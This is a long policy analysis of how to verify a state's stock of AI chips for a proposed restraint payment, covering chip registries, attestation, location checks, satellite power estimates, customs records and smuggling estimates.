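A treaty could demand much better data than this. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member has 120 days to locate and inventory its clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Members must then announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a declaration that would give the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Such chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites, disposal sites and, for a limited time, in transit. The distinction between data centres and storage is useful for a payment because it separates installed chips from chips in boxes.

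An international registry could hold these records, and manufacturers could supply the first entry for each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms record whenever components are transferred or stored along the supply chain, and that chip factories undergo inspections and inventory audits. A state could not then invent a serial number, because the registry would have no record of a factory producing that chip.

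Most of these proposals are meant to find chips that a state is hiding. A state that wants a high baseline has a reason to reveal its chips. This makes the count easier because inspectors can ask the state to produce each chip instead of searching the country for more. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. A payment per chip adds a reason to declare them, and the resulting inventory would help inspectors later, when the same state might want to hide some chips and train a model in secret.

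Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction q of the declared chips is false and they test n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one false chip is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If 5% of the chips a state lists are false, testing 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of catching the state. If 1% are false, it takes 299 tests. These numbers barely depend on the size of the inventory, so they apply to both State A's 500,000 H100e and State B's 50,000. If State B falsely claimed 1% of its total, it would gain only $1 million at the $2,000 rate, so a fairly modest fine would make cheating unprofitable on average. This method works only if the state submits its list before the inspectors choose which chips to test, and if the test detects any false chip it is used on.

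A smuggling case in the United States shows how hard that last part can be. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send AI servers to China. They allege that the men filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to stand in for the real ones, which had already left. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later also passed a Commerce Department audit. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. In October 2026 one of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including smuggling and deceiving the authorities, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов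 с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026).

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of everyone present, look for tampered labels and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is attestation. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so an inspector can send a powered-on chip a random challenge that only the holder of that key can answer correctly. A dummy can't answer on its own, but it could pass the challenge over a network to the real chip in another country, so the inspector should disconnect the machine first.

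They also suggest random return requests, which save the inspector a trip. The inspector picks a serial number from the registry and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. A returned chip is a rather weak basis for a payment, since it can cross several borders in 48 hours and arrives without any evidence that it was ever in a server.

### Checking location from a distance

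A chip that can prove its identity can also help prove its location. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a four-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 400 km away. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends the method as a practical way to detect chips diverted to restricted countries. A 400 km limit can rule out a distant country, but it can't identify the building the chip is in, and near a border it may not identify the country.

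The most direct comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several forms of geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

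This verdict is harsher than that of Avellar and Grunewald, who rate random return requests as highly effective. Return requests look like a form of mail-in inspection, which failed CSET's security criterion. Both papers deal with export controls, where simply making smuggling more expensive is useful. A payer who will send money based on the count needs more certainty, so the stricter criteria seem the better guide.

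The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and compared how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform ping-based checks in any scenario. Feldgoise still says ping-based checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement. The cost advantage of ping-based checks may also be smaller for a restraint payment. Export-control officers look for missing chips among many buyers in many countries, but if a state has moved its chips into a few declared facilities, one visit can cover tens of thousands of them.

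Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, both small compared with a $1 billion payment to State A. They report that a rudimentary version has already worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own for its Blackwell chips. A state that relies on Huawei or Cambricon chips would need those companies to develop their own versions.

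Whether manufacturers will cooperate depends partly on politics. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

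Ping-based checks also miss chips in warehouses, because they work only once a chip is powered and online. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private cable can make a chip appear closer than it is, and that anyone who controls a landmark server can falsify the timings. A restraint payment makes falsification a bigger problem, because the state that wants its chips to look local also controls the territory where the nearest landmarks stand. The payer should at least own those servers and compare their timings with those from servers across the border.

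### Ways to inflate the count

A state can raise its baseline by false reporting (claiming chips it doesn't have) or by real inflation (acquiring more of whatever the payer counts). Several tricks fall between the two.

The simplest way to pad the count is to include old and broken chips. Converting to H100e solves much of the problem with old chips, since 10,000 A100s add only about 3,200 units, provided that inspectors identify the model by attestation and not by its label. Running a timed program on a random sample would expose broken chips, but an hour's test would miss those that fail after a week of continuous work. It would also miss working chips that are too slow or too poorly connected for any developer to train a frontier model on them. A minimum speed per chip would exclude some of these, but not fast chips with poor networking.

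Testing chips doesn't reveal whether they are borrowed, because borrowed chips work normally. Suppose a neighbouring state lends 20,000 H100s for the week of the inspection. A registry would show that they belonged elsewhere a few days before, and the 14-day notice rule would make the transfer a violation if nobody had announced it. Without a registry, the timing of visits matters most. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill accepts "periodic" audits, which give the owner time to move chips out before the auditors arrive. The same warning would let a state move chips in. If twelve counts on random days were averaged, a loan that covered only one of them would add about 1,700 H100e to the count instead of 20,000. A loan that lasted the whole year would pass all these checks, and the payer could object only if the attribution rule assigned chips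 by ownership.

A state with two data centres could also show inspectors the same chips twice, by moving them overnight between visits. It would have to change the serial numbers for the second visit, because anyone comparing the two lists would notice repeats. Made-up numbers would fail a check against the registry, so the best source would be real chips that have disappeared, such as those smuggled to China, whose new owners are unlikely to come forward. Attestation defeats this because the key inside the chip doesn't match the borrowed number.

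If the chips are too old for attestation, inspectors could visit both sites on the same day or seal the racks they have counted. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material. Neither measure stops two states from sharing one set of chips unless the same inspectorate covers both states.

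The hardest case is a machine that a state installs and never runs. The chips are real, working and where the state says they are, so they pass every check described so far. Inspectors would need a record of use to detect that they are idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes power meters and other sensors inside data centres, which would let inspectors compare the computing that a state reports with the electricity its chips consume. The proposal is designed to catch secret training runs, but the same readings would reveal a hall full of idle chips. According to the paper, the technology still has unsolved problems and states could probably get around it for now. In the meantime, a state could run pointless calculations on the chips for the cost of the electricity.

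Idle chips may still deserve to count for something. The payer is buying a state's option to use its chips, and a state that could switch on 50,000 H100s tomorrow has that option whether or not they ran last month. But an idle chip needs a working network and enough electricity to be usable. A state that bought chips only to raise its count has no reason to pay for either, so the payer could credit each site only with the number of chips its power supply can run.

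## Estimating compute from data-centre power and buildings

A data centre's power supply limits how many accelerators it can run, so an outsider who knows the power can estimate the compute without seeing the chips. Power is also easier to observe than chips, because nearly all of it turns into heat and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors.

### From cooling units to megawatts

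Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts built a public database of AI data centres. They learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. A warehouse or factory can look much like a data centre from above, but it lacks the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the sharpest commercial images, where each pixel covers 30 cm or less of ground, the analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit.

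Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit removes, given its type, its size and its fans. That leads to the site's IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 times as much power as its computers at the largest cloud companies, and 1.4 times as much everywhere else. Dividing a 100 MW grid connection by these ratios leaves 83 MW for computing at the largest cloud companies' sites and 71 MW at other sites.

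The cooling model has done well where Epoch AI could check it. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Other estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values available. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Its analysts expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

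Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. These can be used to estimate a site's peak power because operators often install enough backup to cover it, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

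Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number of chips in a data centre, their type and their power use are hard to extract from satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report that cites their argument, accepts that satellite images don't show chips but defends using them to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. In the report's two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

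### Huawei's site at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia for which Huawei has published no chip count. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out the northern zone because it has few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

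Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapour seemed to hang over a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghosting around the fans showed that the blades were turning. They concluded that three buildings were running and expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

A building's cooling system indicates how much equipment the building could hold, but gives little information about how full it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, therefore multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. The table shows the remaining steps of the estimate. Its last column applies only the factor of 1.4 for errors in power, as if everything else were known.

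| Step | Estimate | Range from the power error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity of four buildings, as IT power | 286 MW | 204–400 MW |
| With 76% of racks in use | 217 MW | 155–304 MW |
| Three operating buildings only | 170 MW | 121–238 MW |
| Chips, at about 1.5 kW each with their share of the server | 113,000 | 81,000–158,000 |
| H100e | 81,000 | 58,000–113,000 |

Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, wider than the one in the table. At the invented rate of $2,000 per H100e, Huawei's site would earn China $162 million, but the 90% range would allow a payment anywhere from $72 million to $282 million.

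To convert megawatts to chips, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the company had available, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. They estimated that the first building held a mix of Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs and that the others held only 910Cs, for a total of about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. As a check, they note that the site would then have used 11% of all 910Cs sold, which seems plausible for one of the largest data centres in China.

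It is fairly safe to assume that Huawei fills its own data centre with its own chips. For a company that can also get Nvidia chips, the same 170 MW could power a very different amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site of that name at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100e. That site has a much larger power supply than Huawei's, but its Nvidia chips also need less than half as much power for the same work. Two other sites, covered in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, fall in between.

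| Site | Chips | IT power | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPUs | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 1.80 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C, 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 |

If Horinger ran on the chips in Colossus 2, its 170 MW would support 200,000 H100e instead of 81,000. So a wrong guess about the chips can throw off a compute estimate more than the usual error in estimating power.

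Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 but 18% of its electrical power. A payment per megawatt would therefore give China about two and a half times as much for this site, relative to Colossus 2, as a payment per H100e. The 7% may be out of date, because Epoch AI also publishes a higher and apparently newer figure for Colossus 2, 1.475 million H100e, which would lower the share to 5.5%. Electrical power also understates the effect of upgrades. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2028, while its power rises only from 237 to 395 MW.

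The Colossus 2 estimate is more reliable because the owner has disclosed more. The company's securities filing implies at least 830 MW for the servers, and adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for networking and other equipment gives the 946 MW. Estimates of IT power from the cooling equipment and the generators were about 850 MW and 900 MW respectively. The agreement of all three methods within about 10% is good evidence for the power estimate, but few governments asking for a restraint payment will have a listed company's filing to offer.

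### How small a site can be found

Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably also relatively easy. They say it is unclear how easy one with 1,000 would be to find, and that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. These are expert judgements, not measured success rates. They are based on the size and power draw of large sites, how many of those sites are already publicly known, and what intelligence services can probably do.

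Clusters get much harder to find from their power use as they get smaller, because many more buildings draw as much power. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at only about 500 worldwide, few enough for analysts to check one by one. A group of 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unregistered, draws about 26 kW with cooling. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States have an average draw above 25 kW.

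*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at 10 MW, which it equates with about 10,000 H100e. That conversion assumes efficient chips. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, 10 MW supports fewer than 5,000 H100e, so a state that depends on less efficient chips would find it harder to hide the same amount of compute.

Public databases cover only sites well above that limit. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find. At the Colossus 2 ratio, State A's 500,000 H100e would need 425 MW, State B's 50,000 would need 43 MW and State C's 2,000 would need less than 2 MW. State A's chips would be hard to miss if it kept them together. The other two states would have to tell the payer where to look,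 and would gladly do so, but State C's building would look much like an ordinary office block in a picture.

Electricity meters can detect much smaller sites. Most businesses use far less power at night, while AI chips run around the clock. Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW and found only six whose load was nearly as steady as that of AI chips. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers stole electricity at sites that each used an estimated 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering its lines with the total on its customers' meters and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

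Estimating compute from electricity use works less well when the chips share a meter with a large factory. Parshall says inspectors would have to visit such factories. The method also requires data from the utility, which may belong to the government being paid.

### Official records

The European Union already collects some of what a payer would need. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report every year, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. Detailed rules from 2024 require the reports to include installed IT power, annual energy use and floor area, among other things, but they don't require the number of accelerators. At the ratios in the table above, 500 kW supports between 240 and 590 H100e, so the law covers sites far too small for a satellite search to find. But the European Commission publishes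 only totals for each country and for the Union, so a government that wanted to be paid would have to give the payer the reports for individual sites.

The US federal survey of commercial buildings, CBECS, samples buildings larger than 1,000 square feet and publishes the results without names or addresses. Parshall could use it to estimate how many buildings draw more than 25 kW, but it can't show how much power any particular data centre uses. Federal power-plant statistics cover only plants of 1 MW or more.

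Grid records also leave out power that a site generates for itself. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that Colossus 2 has about 1,300 MW of its own generating capacity, mainly gas turbines, and that only the older Colossus 1 uses the grid. A payer who relied on grid contracts would have counted no power for Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres in the world.

None of these records separates AI from other computing. Xie and colleagues started with 451 candidate sites and found direct public evidence of AI use at 181. They treated the rest as unresolved and gave borderline sites partial weight in their totals. This method is sensible for estimating emissions, but a government would be unlikely to accept a 40% credit for a data centre it knows is full of GPUs.

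### Ways to inflate power

A state could build halls and leave them empty. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. An empty hall therefore costs about a third as much as a full one, and it looks the same from above. At the Colossus 2 ratio, a payer would credit each megawatt with about 1,175 H100e. At $2,000 per H100e, the state would receive $2.4 million per megawatt, far less than the $12 million an empty hall costs. At $31,250, the rate reached after three years in the earlier example, it would receive $37 million per megawatt and profit from building empty halls.

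Data halls also stand empty when no payment is involved. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, and Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building at Horinger. Trivium China (2026) reports that Beijing has repeatedly warned local officials against wastefully building low-quality data centres. A payer who found a half-empty hall would have trouble telling fraud from bad planning.

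Oversized grid connections are cheaper still. A company can contract for 500 MW and install equipment for only 50 MW, and may do so honestly if it plans to expand. If the state owns the utility, it could also waive the fees, and the extra 450 MW would then cost it almost nothing on paper.

Ordinary servers need much less cooling than AI hardware, which is how Cottier and Bye ruled out Horinger's northern zone. Cryptocurrency mining machines are easier to pass off as AI hardware because they pack a lot of power into a small space and run day and night, so their heat and electricity bills resemble those of an AI site. But their chips do only one kind of calculation and can't train a model. A country with large mining farms would only need to relabel them as AI sites, and an inspector would have to open the machines to notice.

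A state could also waste power on electric heaters or pointless calculations. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, running 100 MW for a year costs about $53 million. If the payer mistook that for 100 MW of the chips in Colossus 2, the state would collect $235 million for the term. The state would profit if the baseline depended on one year of readings, but not if it had to keep wasting power for five years, at a cost of $263 million. Electricity is also a small expense for a real AI site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that doubling its price would cut the lifetime value of a 100 MW American data centre, roughly $10 billion, by $441 million.

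Detailed power readings may expose some of this. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who found that the pattern of power draw at a facility's meter can be used to tell training from everyday use of a finished model. A bank of heaters doesn't produce such a pattern, though someone could presumably program one to imitate it.

### Contracted, installed or metered power

A payer could base the payment on the power a site has contracted for, the power its equipment can handle, or the power it uses. Contracted capacity is the easiest to look up and by far the cheapest to fake.

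Installed capacity is a better match for a forgone option because it counts idle chips. The payer can check it with overhead imagery and then by inspecting the site. Faking capacity by building a finished hall costs about $12 million per megawatt, but if nobody inspected the inside, a state could save most of that by putting cooling units on a bare shell.

States can inflate metered use by wasting power, even though it looks like the most demanding standard because they have to pay for the electricity every hour. A meter at the edge of the site counts power used by heaters as well as chips, and a year of wasted power costs only about $0.5 million per megawatt, plus the heaters and the connection. Metering also penalises honest states for idle time. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, so two states with identical hardware could differ by a third in their payments because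 one had more customers.

Metered use is the most expensive measure to fake if the meters are on the racks and inspectors have already identified the chips in them. A state that wanted to cheat would then need real chips and a working hall, which cost about $38 million per megawatt before electricity. The payer could take the H100e figure from the inspection and use the meter only to confirm that the site can run its chips together, for example in an announced test at full load. The test would take a few days of electricity instead of a year's, and a state would lose nothing for having idle chips.

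## Chip imports and customs records

A state controls who enters its data centres and who reads its electricity meters, but it doesn't control what customs officers abroad record when chips are shipped to it. These foreign records are especially useful for accelerators because they come from so few places. A high-end accelerator needs advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks the main packaging process, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC carries out. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report on Epoch AI's research. Almost every other country therefore has to import its accelerators, and each import should match an export in another country's records.

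### Turning customs records into compute

Epoch AI's imports explorer, released in October 2026, uses these records to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. It also uses data on domestic production, which matters mainly for China. The shares given earlier, 72% of compute for the United States and about 10% for China, come from this explorer. The American share is still rising and reportedly reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models, partly because of American export controls.

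Customs records contain values and product codes, not H100e, so any such estimate needs several conversions. The table shows them for an invented country.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Imports of servers, processors and parts | $3 billion |
| After removing ordinary computers (a third) | $2 billion |
| After removing re-exports of $400 million | $1.6 billion |
| Servers, at $400,000 each | 4,000 |
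| Chips, at eight per server | 32,000 |
| H100e, at 2.5 per chip | 80,000 |
| After adding domestic production (none) | 80,000 |

The starting value depends on which product codes the analyst includes, because the Harmonized System, the shared list countries use to classify goods, has no separate code for AI accelerators. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) describe how demand for data-centre components has supported world trade since early 2025. The tables behind their charts, in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026), add up three codes that cover servers, graphics processors and related parts. According to the tables' notes, the total could be too high, because the codes include other products, or too low, because some AI products have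 other codes.

World imports under the three codes were $16.4 billion in February 2023, when AI servers were a much smaller business, and $49.8 billion in July 2025. If ordinary computers still account for about $16 billion a month, they make up a third of the later total, which is the share deducted in the table. The deduction would need to be much larger for a country that buys many office computers and few AI servers.

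Finer customs codes help a little. Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026) used a language model to sort the ten-digit codes in US trade data, and classed 23% of US imports in 2025 as AI-related. But this category covers everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, and countries share only the first six digits of a code. Searching only for graphics processors (GPUs) would work less well, because few appear under their own code. Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* explains that most GPUs bound for the United States leave Taiwan already assembled into computers.

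Assembly in a third country can also make one chip count twice. If a Mexican factory builds a Taiwanese chip into a server for Texas, the chip appears in the imports of both Mexico and the United States until someone subtracts Mexico's exports. Trading hubs cause the same double counting on a larger scale. In OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, Hong Kong was the leading importer of processors in 2023, although it sends many of them on. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that its figures for such hubs include goods that only pass through. The database it relies on also merges Taiwan into "Other Asia", so a payer would need Taiwan's own statistics.

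Converting dollars to compute can introduce an even larger error. Before the United States restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, China imported almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 per H100e. In the Super Micro smuggling case, $2.5 billion allegedly bought about 141,000 H100e, or about $18,000 each. A billion dollars of imports could therefore mean 12,000 H100e or 56,000, depending on the chip model.

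Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100e, compared with about 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggling. Even a perfect customs record would therefore miss about half of the compute inside China. It would also miss the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's 90% range for domestic chips runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. At the invented rate of $2,000 per H100e, the two ends of that range differ by more than $1 billion.

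According to an official speech cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but if it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million. The Chinese government had no restraint payment to gain when it published the figure, so the rough agreement is weak evidence of what it would report to a payer.

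### Comparing both countries' records

Mirror statistics are the two records of one trade flow, kept by the exporting and the importing country. Analysts compare them to find gaps, but they first need to know how large the gaps are when neither side is hiding much. Trade between Taiwan and the United States gives some idea. The Federal Reserve publishes both countries' monthly figures, which for January to July 2025 add up to these totals:

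| Code | Main contents | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units, including servers | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| All three | | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

The totals differ by 3%, but Taiwan records nearly four times as much as the United States under 8471.80. Presumably the two customs services classify the same equipment under different codes. In 2024 the American total was 13% below the Taiwanese one. A payer would do better to compare the totals for all three codes over many months, and shouldn't treat a 10% gap as a sign of fraud.

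The gap between Malaysia's and China's records is far too large for that explanation. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Exporters have a reason to hide these shipments, because Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips since 2025. Chinese buyers have less reason to hide them, because selling such chips isn't illegal in China. If the missing $3.2 billion were all AI servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at the price in the Super Micro case, or 128,000 at $25,000 per H100.

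Exports can be missing from trade statistics when shippers misdeclare them. In October 2026 customs officers found 30 AI servers in the free trade zone of Malaysia's main airport, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shippers had declared them as electric components in transit from one Asian country to another. If the officers had missed them, Malaysia's figures for server exports would not have included them.

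The mismatch between Taiwan and China is larger still. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. Much of the gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia still counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China. The ratio shows that a great deal of equipment takes an indirect route, but not how much of it is restricted. If Chinese customs applied the same method to the Malaysian figures, the $3.8 billion would leave out Taiwanese servers that passed through Malaysia, and the true flow would be larger.

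Unit values give a better idea of what the shipments contain. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which Nanos and colleagues take as evidence that many of the units are AI servers. The servers seized at the Malaysian airport fall within this range, at about $407,000 each.

### Estimates of smuggled compute

Smuggling also makes China's national share harder to estimate precisely. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate uses court cases and press investigations instead of customs data, so it offers a partly independent check on that data.

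Epoch AI's analysts estimated how many AI chips had been smuggled into China, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). They added up the known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100e, and reduced that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. Their median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

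For the other calculation, the analysts multiplied the estimated number of sellers inside China in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They added an allowance for chips that buyers obtained elsewhere, and got a median of about 700,000 H100e. Both calculations used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values from the assumed ranges. The analysts then blended the two results, giving more weight to the one based on allegations.

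The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI's choice of 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e provides limited independent support, because both estimates build on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and share some of its assumptions. Both are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the news of the Super Micro case.

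Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025, when the world total was about 22 million. Adding the low smuggling estimate gives China 7% of the world's compute, and adding the high one gives it 13%. At $2,000 per H100e, the payment would be $3.0 billion with the low estimate and $5.6 billion with the high one. The explorer's figure of about 10% covers a somewhat longer period, but it can hardly be more certain than these estimates.

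Later evidence has documented the routes more than it has narrowed the range. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments were worth $13.4 million, about 0.1% of the cost of 660,000 H100e at $18,000 each. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. For a New York Times investigation, it traced a Vietnamese company that appeared to import restricted servers from Taiwan and also shipped similar hardware.

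Nanos and colleagues put the total much higher, saying that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They say public trade statistics alone show at least $11 billion worth in 2026. At 0.85 to 1.3 kW per H100e, 1.5 GW would be 1.2 to 1.8 million H100e. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, though it covers most of an additional year. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind the 1.5 GW figure, so outsiders can check only the part that comes from public statistics.

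### When a state wants its imports to look larger

Analysts developed these comparisons to find hidden trade, but some of the gaps that smugglers leave would raise a restraint payment based on imports.

Malaysia would benefit without doing anything if a payer credited each country with its server imports minus its recorded exports. China recorded $3.2 billion of server imports from Malaysia that Malaysia didn't record as exports, so those servers would stay in Malaysia's baseline even though they had left for China. At the price in the Super Micro case, they would count as 180,000 H100e, worth about $360 million in payments at $2,000 each. The payer could avoid this by subtracting what Malaysia's trading partners record as imports from Malaysia, where that is higher than Malaysia's own export figure.

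The sums involved can change quickly. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. At $20,000 per H100e, the price implied by the invented country above, the March 2025 shipments could amount to more than 90,000 H100e. It was unclear at the time whether the systems were for Malaysian data centres or for buyers elsewhere.

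A state could inflate its recorded imports by overstating invoices. Suppose a state-owned company buys 1,000 AI servers for $400 million through a friendly trading firm, which bills it for $800 million and secretly returns the difference. If the baseline follows import values, the servers count as 40,000 H100e instead of 20,000, and the payment rises by $40 million. The state's main costs are bank charges and the trading firm's fee, since any import tax goes back to its own treasury.

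Mirror statistics, which compare the two countries' trade records, would reveal the inflated price if the exporting country's customs service saw the true one. If the false invoice travelled with the goods from the start, both countries would record $800 million and the records would match. The price of $800,000 per server would look suspicious, but the state could say it had bought a newer model. The manufacturer's records would settle the matter because they show how many servers it shipped and which chips they held. Basing payments on the number of chips instead of their dollar value would also remove the reason to inflate the price.

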